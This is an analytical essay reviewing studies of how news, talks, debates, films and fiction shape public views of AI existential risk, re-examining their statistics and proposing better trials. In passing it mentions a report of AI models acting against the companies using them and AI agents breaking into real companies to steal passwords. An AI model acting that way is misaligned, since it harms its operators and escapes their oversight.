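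Critics of these warnings often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. One group read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories that presented AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

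The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a 5-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the answers had an SD of about 1.2, which is common for such scales, these increases are a little over 0.2 SD, a fair-sized effect for a minute or two of reading. But on a 10-point scale, also used in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 points, only about half as large relative to the length of the scale.

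That last result would be significant by itself, but Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 predictions across the three experiments. Even if none of the effects were real, three or four predictions would pass the usual one-in-twenty test by luck. Hoes and Gilardi therefore applied a stricter standard. The results on the 5-point scale meet it, but the result on the 10-point scale doesn't.

The question was also ambiguous, because it asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone who thinks AI could wipe out humanity but almost certainly won't has no good way to answer. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about how likely each problem was within ten years and how serious it would be.

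The experiments showed no consistent sign that reading about extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. In the first, people who read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale, a difference that fell just short of significance after correction. The third and largest experiment showed no such drop. In every group, people thought present harms were much more likely than existential ones.

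*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, accepts that these results count against distraction in individuals, but points out that they leave open what happens to research funding and regulators' attention. Institutions could still be distracted, because a ministry with one AI team has to choose what the team works on, whereas a newspaper reader can worry about two things at once.

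### The "Doomsday" packet

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* reports an experiment in which 718 Americans read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about either chatbots or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest what to watch or buy. Some versions used human-like language, describing the system as thinking and deciding, and others described it as a tool. The wording made little or no difference to the answers on nearly every question.

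Another 97 people read a packet that the researchers called "Doomsday". It contained excerpts from a white paper on catastrophic AI risks, a New York Times article about the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the dangers, and an Anthropic report on AI models that act against the companies using them. Afterward, they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith that testing can make AI safe.

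To avoid repetition, the researchers asked different questions before and after about whether humans might lose control of AI, and the later ones were harder to agree with. Beforehand, people judged statements such as the claim that AI can influence opinions. Afterwards, one statement was that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. So the 0.14 fall in the Doomsday readers' average score doesn't show that they became less worried, and the other readers' scores fell much further.

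| Change in average score, on five-step scales | "Doomsday" readers | Readers of neutral packets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.55 | +0.4 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.18 | −0.5 |
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.5 |

The study calls the result on loss of control inconclusive because it tests only the change within the Doomsday group. Compared with the other readers, that group became noticeably more worried, with a gap of about 0.6 against people who read about recommendation systems but only 0.2 against people who read about chatbots. The chatbot packet included an article saying that nobody fully understands how these models work. One of the later questions was whether AI may act in ways that nobody fully understands, so those readers had more or less been given the answer.

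The Doomsday packet may have had a larger effect than Hoes and Gilardi's headlines because it was much longer, or because readers had to pass a comprehension test. No participant in either experiment saw opposing arguments.

### The warnings people find least compelling

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked what kind of warning might get people to sign a petition or contact a politician. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed 1,063 Americans sets of four, asking which message in each set was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children second, and those about existential risk last.

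Two of the four writers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to build public pressure for AI regulation, and a third works for Blue State, a campaign agency. The paper argues at length that extinction is a bad theme for campaigners before it presents the test. Neither fact makes the result wrong, and Seismic would gain little from misleading itself about which messages work. The writers also say they want the catastrophic risks dealt with, but they expect to achieve this through public anger about jobs and chatbots.

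The test measures preference, so it can't show whether any message changed a belief. Some theme would come last even if people found all 18 messages moving. Each person also saw each message only three or four times, and each theme's score depends on three sentences. The mental health theme did badly mostly because of one message, a very short story about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real. A different sentence might have moved the theme up the ranking.

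Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low score for existential risk to people's tendency to avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They concede that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI. The third explanation suggests that dramas could have an advantage over slogans, because they can show particular people facing the danger. In the satellite experiment described earlier, a story built around the reader's own life made the risk feel closer and changed opinions about policy.

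The Seismic result is consistent with the headline experiments, because an extinction warning can raise people's estimates of the danger and still be the message least likely to get them to write to their senators.

### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physicist who works on science education at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues, before the audience asked questions. The format was close to the two-sided one that slightly improves persuasion in O'Keefe's meta-analysis.

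Kestin and Soares polled the audience beforehand and afterwards, asking for the probability that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming companies carry on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. They also said how confident they were, and whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war.

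Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report the answers of the 89 people who completed both polls. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them. The median's larger rise, from 50% to 70%, is a move of only one answer range, because the ranges there are 20 points wide. Agreement on the global priority had little room to grow and rose from 93% to 96%, or about two people, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

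People who said they had known a little about the subject moved most, by 12 points on average, and none of them moved down. Those who said they had known a great deal moved by 3 points. Of the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down. Newcomers may have moved more because they were hearing the arguments for the first time. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and people surprised by the talk may have been more likely both to raise their estimates and to say they had known little.

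The audience was self-selected, having chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and was already worried. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median answer to nearly the same question was 5%, though that version didn't ask people to assume that companies carry on unimpeded. In earlier polls, about 70% of American voters and 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the global priority statement. Some of the high starting estimates may also come from people who had no idea and chose the range labelled "roughly a coin flip". A talk that moves this audience by six points might move a doubtful one further, or not at all.

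Only 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended answered. If none of the others changed their minds, the share of the audience who raised their estimate would be 16% instead of 33%. Bored or annoyed people may have been more likely to leave without answering.

The poll had no control group of people who answered the same questions twice without hearing the talk, so the effect of the arguments can't be separated from the effect of spending an hour thinking about the subject or wanting to be polite to the speaker. Such a comparison can change the conclusion, as it did for the Doomsday readers, whose scores on loss of control seemed to move in the wrong direction until they were compared with other readers' scores. Soares also co-wrote the analysis of his own talk. The paper admits most of these problems, including the pressure to agree, but still concludes that the event caused the changes.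 That is probably true for the 15 people who had known only a little, because nine of them moved up and none moved down.

### The Munk Debate

The Munk Debates are public debates in Toronto. The audience votes at the start and the end, and the side that gains more votes wins. On 22 June 2023 the motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, argued for it. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* describes the event as sold out, so the audience was self-selected.

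Before the debate, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against, and 92% said they might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports an official result of a three-point swing against the motion and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

Von Wendt (2023), who openly supported the losing side, explains in the blog post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* how the organisers got the second figure. The voting system failed at the end, so they asked people to vote later by email. They first published a result of 61% for the motion, then a final result of 64%. Nobody outside the organisation seems to know how many people replied.

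A poll percentage can change even when nobody has changed their mind. If 1,000 people voted at the start and all held the same opinion at the end, but opponents of the motion were slightly more likely to answer the email, the final result would show a swing against the motion.

| | Votes before | Share who reply | Votes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 670 | 35% | 235 |
| Against | 330 | 40% | 132 |
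| Percentage for | 67% | | 64% |

That reproduces the official result exactly. If only 31% of supporters had replied, the second poll would have shown 61%, the figure first reported. Perhaps people who disagreed with the motion left the hall thinking their side had won and were more willing to vote again. Even if both sides were equally likely to reply, chance could move the percentage by about four points either way with this many replies.

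It is just as easy to underestimate how many people changed their minds. A few days after the debate, Munk Debates (2023) introduced a news article by saying that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but three points was the net movement. Among 1,000 people, 30 might have moved from supporting the motion to opposing it, or 180 might have moved one way and 150 the other. In the second case, a third of the audience changed sides, far more than the net figure suggests. Harvard's poll avoided both problems by matching each person's two answers.

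A yes-or-no vote also doesn't show how people interpreted the motion. According to von Wendt's summary, Tegmark put the risk at more than 10% and LeCun compared it to the risk from an asteroid. An audience member who put the risk at 2% could have voted either way, depending on whether she considered 2% a threat. She might also have lowered her estimate from 20% to 2% during the debate without changing her vote.

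Von Wendt suggests that LeCun seemed moderate because he sat next to Mitchell, who dismissed the danger altogether. If so, a playwright could get the same effect by giving a cautious character a more extreme ally. The vote can't show whether this happened, and its three-point swing was small compared with the median of about six points in 33 Munk Debates since 2008. In 2018 the organisers announced that the nationalist Steve Bannon had won over part of the audience, but the next day they said that a technical error had produced the figures and that there had been no net change.

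### Plays in which the audience gives the verdict

Some plays already collect votes. In Ayn Rand's *Night of January 16th*, which reached Broadway in 1935, members of the audience sit as the jury, and their verdict decides the ending. The best-known modern example is *Terror* (2015) by Ferdinand von Schirach, a German lawyer and novelist. It stages the murder trial of a fighter pilot who shot down a hijacked passenger plane against orders. The plane had 164 people on board and was heading towards a stadium holding 70,000. After the closing speeches the audience votes, and the actors perform the matching ending.

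German, Austrian and Swiss television broadcast a film version in October 2016 and asked viewers to vote by phone or online. About 87% of those who voted in Germany acquitted the pilot. Nobody asked viewers what they thought beforehand, so the figure doesn't show whether the drama changed anyone's mind. Most people may find it obvious that 164 deaths are better than 70,000, and would have said so after reading one paragraph about the case.

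*Terror* does, though, have advantages for measuring a drama's effect. Almost everybody in the theatre votes, because the ending depends on it. The script stays much the same from one production to the next, so results from many audiences can be added up. Theatres could also cheaply turn the vote into an experiment. Staff could give half the seats, chosen at random, a one-paragraph summary of the case and a ballot before the play starts, while the other half vote only at the end. The two halves should differ only by chance, so the difference between their votes would measure the effect of sitting through the play rather than reading the summary. Nobody would have to vote twice or miss the performance. The result would apply only to people who buy tickets to such plays, but it wouldn't depend on anyone answering an email.

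*Oversight* would suit this well because it ends before the committee decides whether to give the AI company what it wants, so the audience could vote on the decision. Of the four things a drama might change, the vote would measure only support for an action, and only within the story. A viewer might vote to shut down a fictional AI that hates mankind and see no reason to regulate a real one.

Theatres could also change the play from night to night, for instance by swapping which side speaks last. But people in the same audience hear the same performance and the same laughter, so their answers aren't independent. If 2% of the variation in answers comes from which night people attended, an audience of 100 provides only about as much information as 34 people surveyed separately. A theatre that randomised nights would therefore need roughly three times as many people as an online experiment.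 It would also need a good number of nights, because a difference between just two could easily come from something like an actor having a cold.

### What a proper trial would compare

*Writing Doom* is a convenient candidate for a randomized trial because it is short and free to watch. A trial needs at least three groups. The first would watch the film. The second would hear a plain talk of the same length making the same points, ideally delivered by someone as likeable as Max. The third would watch an unrelated short film. All three would answer the same questions before and after, including their estimate of the chance that people lose control of a superintelligence. With some invented figures, the results might look like this:

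| Group | Average estimate before | Two weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Writing Doom* | 20% | 29% | +9 |
| Plain talk | 20% | 27% | +7 |
| Unrelated film | 20% | 23% | +3 |

A before-and-after poll of the film's audience, like Harvard's, would report a rise of nine points. Three of those points would have occurred without the film, perhaps because of the news or because the first questionnaire got people thinking, so the film's effect is six points. The plain talk's effect is four points, so the characters and plot added two. A trial without the talk could show that the film changes opinion, but not whether it does so because it is a drama.

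The two-point difference is the hardest to detect. As the previous section noted, finding a difference of 0.1 SD takes about 1,600 people in each group. Asking the questions beforehand as well reduces that number, because much of the variation between people comes from how worried they already were. If people's first and second answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first cuts the number needed by about half, to around 820 per group. If a fifth of them fail to come back two weeks later, the researchers should start with about 1,025 per group.

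The first questionnaire should come some days earlier and mix AI with other subjects, so that participants don't guess the purpose. The invitation shouldn't mention AI either, or the volunteers will resemble the Harvard audience. Researchers should follow up with everyone, including people who stopped watching halfway through. If the doubters stop watching *Writing Doom* and only the others answer, the film will look more convincing than it is. The email vote in Toronto could have shifted for the same reason, without anyone changing their mind.

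Each of the four outcomes needs its own question. Researchers could test how well participants can picture an escape by asking them to describe one in their own words. Readers who don't know what each participant watched could then score the descriptions. The policy questions should include policies the film never mentions. If support rises equally for every policy, viewers have probably become more worried about AI in general without following the argument.

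A fourth group could watch the film and then hear a well-informed optimist, a character these dramas tend to leave out. An effect that remains after a good reply is more impressive than one measured without a reply. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, the Doomsday packet and the Harvard talk don't provide this test, although Kestin at least raised objections.

Participants in a trial also watch because the researchers pay them to. Before assigning participants to groups, the researchers should show them a few film descriptions and ask which film they would choose to watch. They could then report the effect separately for people who picked *Writing Doom*. If the film changes the minds only of people who would never have chosen it, it will have an effect in the trial but little effect after an ordinary release.

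## Surveys of viewers and interviews with them

Nobody seems to have run a trial like that, so most of the evidence about ordinary viewers comes from asking them what they watch and what they think. In the July 2019 survey behind *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, 40% of people across eight countries named films or television shows as a source of what they had learned about AI, nearly as many as named television reports (42%) or social media (45%). Only 13% named their own use of AI products. One American asked whether nobody else watched science fiction, since it always ends badly.

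Researchers can't easily find people who have never been exposed to films about AI. In a 2016 CBS News poll, only 19% of respondents had seen none of the listed AI films, which included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Researchers therefore compare people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little, or people who find it realistic with people who don't.

### Who expects a takeover?

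For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020. From a list of things AI can do, 624 people chose "replace human jobs" and 532 chose "run surveillance on people". Only 228, or 19%, chose "take over the world".

About as many people said they got information about AI from entertainment (560) as from the news (572), and respondents could name both. Those who named entertainment were no more likely than other respondents to think AI could take over the world. They were more likely to think it could replace jobs or spy on people, but so were those who named the news.

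This is some evidence that films don't spread the idea of an AI takeover, though people may have forgotten that they got the idea from a film.

The survey also asked whether entertainment media represent AI realistically. Of the people with a view, 455 said yes and 175 said no. Among those who took a side on whether they could have an emotional relationship with an AI, 42% of the first group thought they could, compared with 15% of the second. Nader and colleagues describe the first group as "nearly 4 times more likely" to think so, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The first group's percentage was a little under three times the second's, which is still a large difference.

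### A result that fails a recalculation

Nader and colleagues also report that people who found the portrayals realistic were 1.3 times more likely to believe that AI could take over the world, with a p-value of .005, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large once in 200 times. That result doesn't match the published counts.

| Do entertainment media represent AI realistically? | Chose "take over the world" | Did not | Share who chose it |
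|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 108 | 347 | 24% |
| No | 33 | 142 | 19% |

If opinions about films made no difference, both groups should have chosen "take over the world" at the same rate, 22.4% (141 of 630). That would be about 102 people in the first group and 39 in the second, but the actual numbers were 108 and 33. A chi-square test squares the gap between the actual and expected numbers in each of the table's four cells, divides it by the expected number and adds up the results. The total is 1.73, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the .05 level. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 19% of the time (p ≈ .19).

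The other four comparisons that Nader and colleagues made in this way are still significant when recalculated from their counts. The .005 for takeover may be a simple slip, or it may come from a different test. Their methods section describes sorting answers into agree, neither and disagree, so they may have compared three groups and then printed only two of them. In all, 228 people chose "take over the world", which leaves 87 among the 592 who didn't take a side on realism. The same subtraction works for jobs and surveillance:

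| View of how media represent AI | People | Take over the world | Replace human jobs | Run surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 455 | 24% | 54% | 45% |
| Unrealistic | 175 | 19% | 69% | 59% |
| Neither, or no answer | 592 | 15% | 43% | 37% |

A chi-square test on all three groups gives a p-value for takeover of about .001, which isn't .005 either. Most of that result would come from the people with no view, who chose fewer items of every kind, perhaps because the subject or the questionnaire didn't interest them much. According to the methods section, the researchers ran no chi-square tests on questions that allowed several answers, as this one did, so it's hard to reconstruct what they did.

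The survey therefore doesn't settle whether people who believe the films are likelier to expect a takeover. The true gap could plausibly lie anywhere from 12 points in that direction to 2 points in the other. The abstract nevertheless lists apocalyptic robots as one of two things that people who trust screen portrayals are likelier to believe in. Those people were also clearly more hopeful. Among respondents who were either optimistic or pessimistic about AI's future, 83% of those who found the portrayals realistic were optimistic, against 64% of those who didn't.

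Even a solid link would be hard to interpret, since someone who already expects a takeover will find *The Terminator* realistic. The term "entertainment media" also covers very different stories. When respondents rated individual titles, 57% called *Black Mirror* realistic and 54% *Her*, but only 35% the *Terminator* films. Many of those who found screen AI realistic may have been thinking of something like Samantha, the AI in *Her*, which would fit their greater openness to a relationship with an AI.

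Nader and colleagues also held focus groups with students and staff at the University of Texas, who watched clips of films including *Terminator 2*. Only one participant thought a doomsday scenario was realistic. That person thought an AI that was "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another" might destroy the world by accident while optimising some product, a scenario unlike the film's and close to Bostrom's paperclip factory. This suggests that a viewer can find Skynet unrealistic and still worry about superintelligence.

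### Do science-fiction fans like AI more, or fear it more?

In the March 2020 survey that included the experiment with pictures of Skynet and Siri, the 1,936 respondents were also asked how often they watched science fiction. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) analysed those answers in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* and interviewed 1,205 of the same people again in autumn 2020.

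Respondents first wrote down what came to mind when they thought of AI. About 29% mentioned robots, 13% mentioned something dangerous or out of control, and 9% mentioned a benefit to society. Another 11% named a science-fiction portrayal. Only 35 people, fewer than 2%, named the *Terminator* films or Skynet. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely to name a fictional AI but no more likely to mention dangers.

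In March, frequent viewers also supported AI about as much as other people did, after Brewer and colleagues adjusted for age, education, politics and several other factors. By the autumn, their support hadn't changed noticeably more or less than other people's. The difference in change between the most and least frequent viewers was probably less than a quarter of a point in either direction on the survey's scale from 0 to 4.

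Viewing did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Among people who followed technology news closely, science-fiction fans ended up more favourable to AI than people who didn't watch the genre (2.89 against 2.30). But among fans, those who often talked about technology with friends and family ended up less favourable than those who never did (1.77 against 2.65). Brewer and colleagues suggest that news about AI, which was mostly positive, helped fans see the menacing films as exaggerated. Menacing plots may also make better conversation than friendly ones, and talking about them may make people warier.

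The second idea fits Gamson's view of films as material for conversation. But these scores are predictions for people at the extremes of both habits, and probably few respondents were. Together with a third combination, the two patterns raised the share of the differences between people that the model explained from 48.5% to 49.3%. The two patterns are therefore better treated as ideas to test than as findings.

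Two other surveys found a link with viewing in general, but in opposite directions. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about two technologies that don't exist: uploading human minds to a computer, and terraforming (changing another planet so that people can live there). The more science fiction people watched, the more they supported both. The gap between people who watched almost every day and people who rarely watched was nearly one point out of 4 for mind uploading and about half a point for terraforming. Frequent viewers also thought terraforming was more likely to happen, but they didn't think the same of mind uploading.

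Screen portrayals of mind uploading are often grim, as in the *Black Mirror* episode that Brandt showed to students. So a frightening story about a technology doesn't necessarily coincide with opposition to it, and may even make it seem more exciting. However, the survey had no question about fear, and neither technology is likely to seize power.

The researchers also found that people who felt more immersed in science fiction supported terraforming more, and they suggest that immersion explains part of the effect of viewing. But they recorded anyone who watched less than a few times a month as not immersed at all, so their measure of immersion partly reflects how often people watch.

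An older, nationally representative survey of 1,541 people found that about 26% had a heightened fear of autonomous robots and AI, and that exposure to science fiction predicted this fear. Similarly, heavy science-fiction viewers in Young and Carpenter's experiment were more opposed to autonomous weapons.

These results don't necessarily conflict, because the surveys covered different topics. A keen viewer might want the government to fund AI research, look forward to a terraformed Mars, feel nervous about robots and strongly oppose giving them guns. A question about "AI" in general would miss most of these distinctions.

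### Why viewing habits can't show what films do

Suppose half of a group of 1,000 people love technology and half don't much care for it. Of the technology lovers, 60% watch a lot of science fiction and 70% support AI. Of the others, 20% watch a lot and 40% support AI. Suppose also that within each half, watching science fiction makes no difference to support for AI.

Of the 400 frequent viewers, 300 would then be technology lovers, and 250 (62.5%) would support AI. Of the 600 people who seldom watch, 200 would be technology lovers, and 300 (50%) would support AI. A survey would find a 12.5-point gap that films did not cause.

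Researchers deal with this by comparing people who are alike in other respects, but they can do so only for traits they have measured, and only as well as they measured them. In the 2024 survey, they controlled for age, politics, religion, income and how closely people followed science news. They did not measure how much people enjoy imagining the future, which could easily lead someone both to science fiction and to support for settling Mars.

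People may also choose films that suit what they already feel. The 2024 researchers say they can't tell whether the feelings or the films came first, though they doubt that many people feel strongly enough about terraforming to choose films on that basis.

Interviewing the same people twice helps with this problem. Brewer and colleagues could compare people who had the same opinion in March and check whether the frequent viewers' opinions had changed differently by autumn. But if someone has watched science fiction for thirty years, her March answers already reflect any influence it had on her. A six-month study can measure only what another six months of viewing adds, which may be very little even if the first thirty years mattered a lot.

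The measures are also rough. "Science fiction" covers both *Star Wars* and *Colossus*, and people don't remember very accurately how often they watch things. Both problems tend to hide real links, so the lack of an overall effect in Brewer and colleagues' study doesn't prove that films have none. Comparing countries doesn't settle the question either. In the eight-country survey, 33% of Canadians but only 9% of Indians had worried reactions to AI, although Hollywood films reach audiences in both countries. Other factors must explain much of that gap, probably including a known tendency of online panels in India to give answers that sound agreeable.

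### Sixty students in Budapest

Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 undergraduates, aged 19 to 23, at universities in Budapest, and asked them to describe the future instead of choosing from a list. They interviewed 30 between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and a different 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. None of the students studied science or technology or worked in computing, and only 15 said they liked science fiction.

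Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. The interviewers asked students to imagine a very bad and a very good future involving AI and robots, and separately asked what they expected to happen.

The students talked easily about bad futures. One described a world in flames, with people running away and fighting a civil war against robots, then a machine dictatorship, then survivors living in small communities. He added that it was probably from a film whose title he couldn't remember. Another, asked for a bad future, said only "Like the Matrix!" About a third of the students used films as shorthand in this way and expected the interviewer to fill in the rest.

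The students' descriptions of good futures were mostly short and vague. The most common theme was that life would be easier. One student said that healthcare and education would be much better and every country would be safer. Others described machines that wash dishes or a house that obeys spoken commands, roughly better versions of what they already had. Only a few students drew on films for a good future. They used *Star Wars*, *Her* and *Elysium*, even though *Elysium* is about a luxurious space station for the rich above a ruined Earth. Some students used the pleasant opening scenes of a film, before things go wrong.

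Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the AI futures imagination gap. More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. Some said the good one was easier, but Vicsek and Pinter suspect that a few of them were being hopeful, since one said it was easier because he wanted it to happen.

Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without being prompted. Eight said it had not influenced them, though seven of them had brought it up themselves. Some had never seen the films they mentioned and knew the plots from friends, memes and jokes. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

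Yet the students rarely treated the films as forecasts. Six said science fiction was entirely unrealistic and two said it was highly realistic. Most of the rest thought it contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it. Several pointed out that films need conflict to attract viewers. A few had become more positive about AI because the films seemed so unfair to it.

The gap concerns what these students could picture, and it didn't make them pessimistic. They thought the modest good futures, with robots doing the housework, were more likely than the robot wars.

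### Is science fiction to blame for the gap?

Vicsek and Pinter think people lack ready-made stories about good futures because science fiction supplies mainly bad ones. Some of the students gave the same explanation. Pintér, one of the two interviewers, also wrote *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (2026), a Hungarian review of English-language research. According to the review, early science fiction was more hopeful, but utopias lost much of their credibility after two world wars, dictatorships that had begun as utopian projects, and the threat of nuclear war. Pintér considers *Star Trek* almost the only prominent modern exception.

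Films about AI could plausibly explain why people describe a bad future in more detail than a good one, but the interviews can't test this. Disaster may be easier to describe than happiness, whatever the subject. A war between people and robots has sides, events and an ending, while a world where everyone is healthy and free of chores gives people no story to tell. An interviewer could check by asking the same questions about a technology that films have mostly ignored, such as new kinds of battery. If people described the bad future in much more detail there too, films about AI wouldn't be the main cause.

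A more direct test would randomly assign people to watch either a film that shows a detailed and attractive future with AI or something else, then ask everyone to describe a good future. Richer descriptions from the first group would support Vicsek and Pinter's explanation.

Hopeful stories about AI might not make people hopeful. In *Scary Robots*, Cave and Coughlan asked a representative sample of the British public to react to eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four dark. A large majority of the eight caused more concern than excitement, so at least one of the hopeful stories must have. For example, people who hear about a life without work may think first about how they would pay the rent.

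Vicsek and Pinter care about the gap mainly for political reasons. If people can't picture a good future, they can argue only about what to prevent, and companies or governments decide what to aim for. One student similarly said that without positive utopias people would just keep adapting to whatever technology appeared. Vicsek and Pinter recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there. This may well be worth doing, but the interviews contain no evidence that it would close the gap among the wider public.

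### A disaster two centuries away

Many students accepted that something like the events in the films might happen eventually, but typically thought it was 100 to 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter call this temporal distancing. It lets someone agree that a danger is real without having to do anything about it. They cite psychological research suggesting that threats motivate people less when they seem far off.

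The interview guide may have encouraged students to choose distant dates for a machine uprising a little, because it asked for long-term visions 50 to 100 years ahead. But many chose dates later than that range, so the questions probably don't explain all of it. These dates are also far later than 2027, when some forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher, though the arrival of such a machine and a machine uprising are different events.

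The students' good futures, by contrast, were close to the present. Vicsek and Pinter think this pattern distorts public debate, because the dangers people can describe most vividly seem remote, and people have no equally memorable story about biased software or lost jobs. The headline experiments suggest that warnings about extinction don't reduce individuals' concern about these present harms. They don't show whether warnings about extinction or present harms lead people to act.

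Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because the concerns resemble film plots. If so, a film like *The Terminator* could make a warning about loss of control less credible. But they present this as an implication of the interviews and don't report how many students, if any, dismissed concerns for this reason. An experiment could test the idea by giving all participants the same warning from a scientist and mentioning Skynet to only half of them.

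Scientists can also use films to dismiss other people's concerns. Pintér describes research from 2010 in which Jenny Kitzinger interviewed scientists and policymakers and studied documents and media coverage. She argued that scientists used science fiction as an alibi. By blaming films for the public's fears about a technology, they could avoid debating whether the fears were reasonable, even though they didn't know whether viewers believed the films. Kitzinger's work wasn't specifically about superintelligence, but her point applies to anyone who answers concerns about controlling AI by saying that people have watched too many films.

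### Before and after ChatGPT

In the first round of interviews, many students had never used an advanced AI system and had little besides science fiction to go on. Some had tried Siri but didn't think it counted. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They relied less on films, and their worries were more immediate ones about misinformation, jobs and whether software would make fair decisions.

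The students' views on art changed too. In 2021–22, they often assumed that a machine couldn't be truly creative, at least in the foreseeable future. By 2024–25 that assumption had mostly disappeared, and some worried that AI was already taking over work they had thought only humans could do.

Some students thought that AI's rapid progress made the films look less far-fetched, while others who had used AI concluded that the films exaggerated. After using AI, students still found good futures hard to describe, and the new ones were often just slightly more convenient versions of the present.

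The comparison is limited because Vicsek and Pinter interviewed different students in the two rounds, so they couldn't track how any one student's views changed. They also don't give separate counts for each round, and with 30 people in each, a difference of several students could easily be due to chance. The news had also changed between the rounds, and the students had heard a great deal about AI whether or not they used it.

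The 50 out of 60 does not show that 83% of the public thinks about AI through films, because the students were young, educated, urban and not technical, and they lived in one city. Older people may have seen fewer dystopias, and Vicsek and Pinter cite research suggesting that fear of AI is lower among younger and better-educated people. The Hungarian setting may matter less than it seems to, because the students mentioned only foreign science fiction, mostly from Hollywood. The interviews also ended in February 2025, more than a year before AI agents started breaking into real companies. A student who expected a robot uprising in two centuries might now expect it sooner, or might see password theft by AI agents as unrelated to robots.

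### What experts thought was missing

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars online in summer 2020, asking which stories about AI were common and which were missing. The scholars came from fields including computing, literature and ethics. They said the common stories went to extremes, with AI either solving every problem or destroying everyone's job, or humanity itself. One said the world was going through "a little bit of a 'story crisis'". When they talked about science fiction, the scholars mentioned *The Terminator* most often and HAL next.

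Experts and students agree that good stories about AI are in short supply, but they want different ones. Most of the experts wanted modest, realistic stories about what AI already did in places that few stories cover, such as farms, factories and postal depots. They also wanted to hear from people whom the usual stories leave out. One participant with very poor eyesight longed for self-driving cars, while their partner hated the idea. Vicsek and Pinter think realism isn't enough and call for more ambitious visions of how society could change. Their students could already describe modest improvements, so realistic stories about such improvements probably wouldn't have helped them much.

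Almost all of the experts thought superintelligence belonged in fiction, and many thought it distracted people from current problems. One said human-level AI was more a question for science fiction than a realistic expectation. Another called the idea that AI could substitute for people "absolute nonsense". These views have aged badly. By autumn 2026, AI was writing most of the code at Google DeepMind, and a story that followed the experts' advice on realism in 2020 would have been out of date within a few years. The experts also complained about who tells the stories, because they thought technology companies had too much influence over what people hoped for from AI. That complaint doesn't depend on their forecast, and those companies have not become any less influential since.

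Chubb and colleagues say they studied what experts believe about AI stories, not the stories or the public. The experts assumed that the term "artificial intelligence" makes people think of humanoid robots and the *Terminator* films. The American surveys suggest that the experts were right about the robots but mostly wrong about the *Terminator*.

### Where surveys and interviews disagree

The findings differ most on how often people think of films. In Brewer and colleagues' survey, 11% named a fictional AI, while in Budapest 83% did. The American respondents had one text box, and many wrote a single word. The Budapest students had up to an hour and were asked directly to imagine disaster, so the two figures measure different things. Most people don't think of films first when they hear "AI", but many seem to turn to them when they have to describe how AI could go wrong.

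Surveys and interviews also seem to give conflicting results on whether AI on screen is mainly good or bad. When Nader and colleagues asked which images came to mind, more people chose helpful robots (647) than killer robots (527), whereas the students had few friendly films to draw on. But a helpful robot like R2-D2 is a character, and doesn't show what a good society with superintelligent machines would be like. *Terminator 2* has a loyal robot, but the future it shows is a ruined world. This may be why viewers who have seen dozens of likeable robots still find it hard to imagine living well alongside them.

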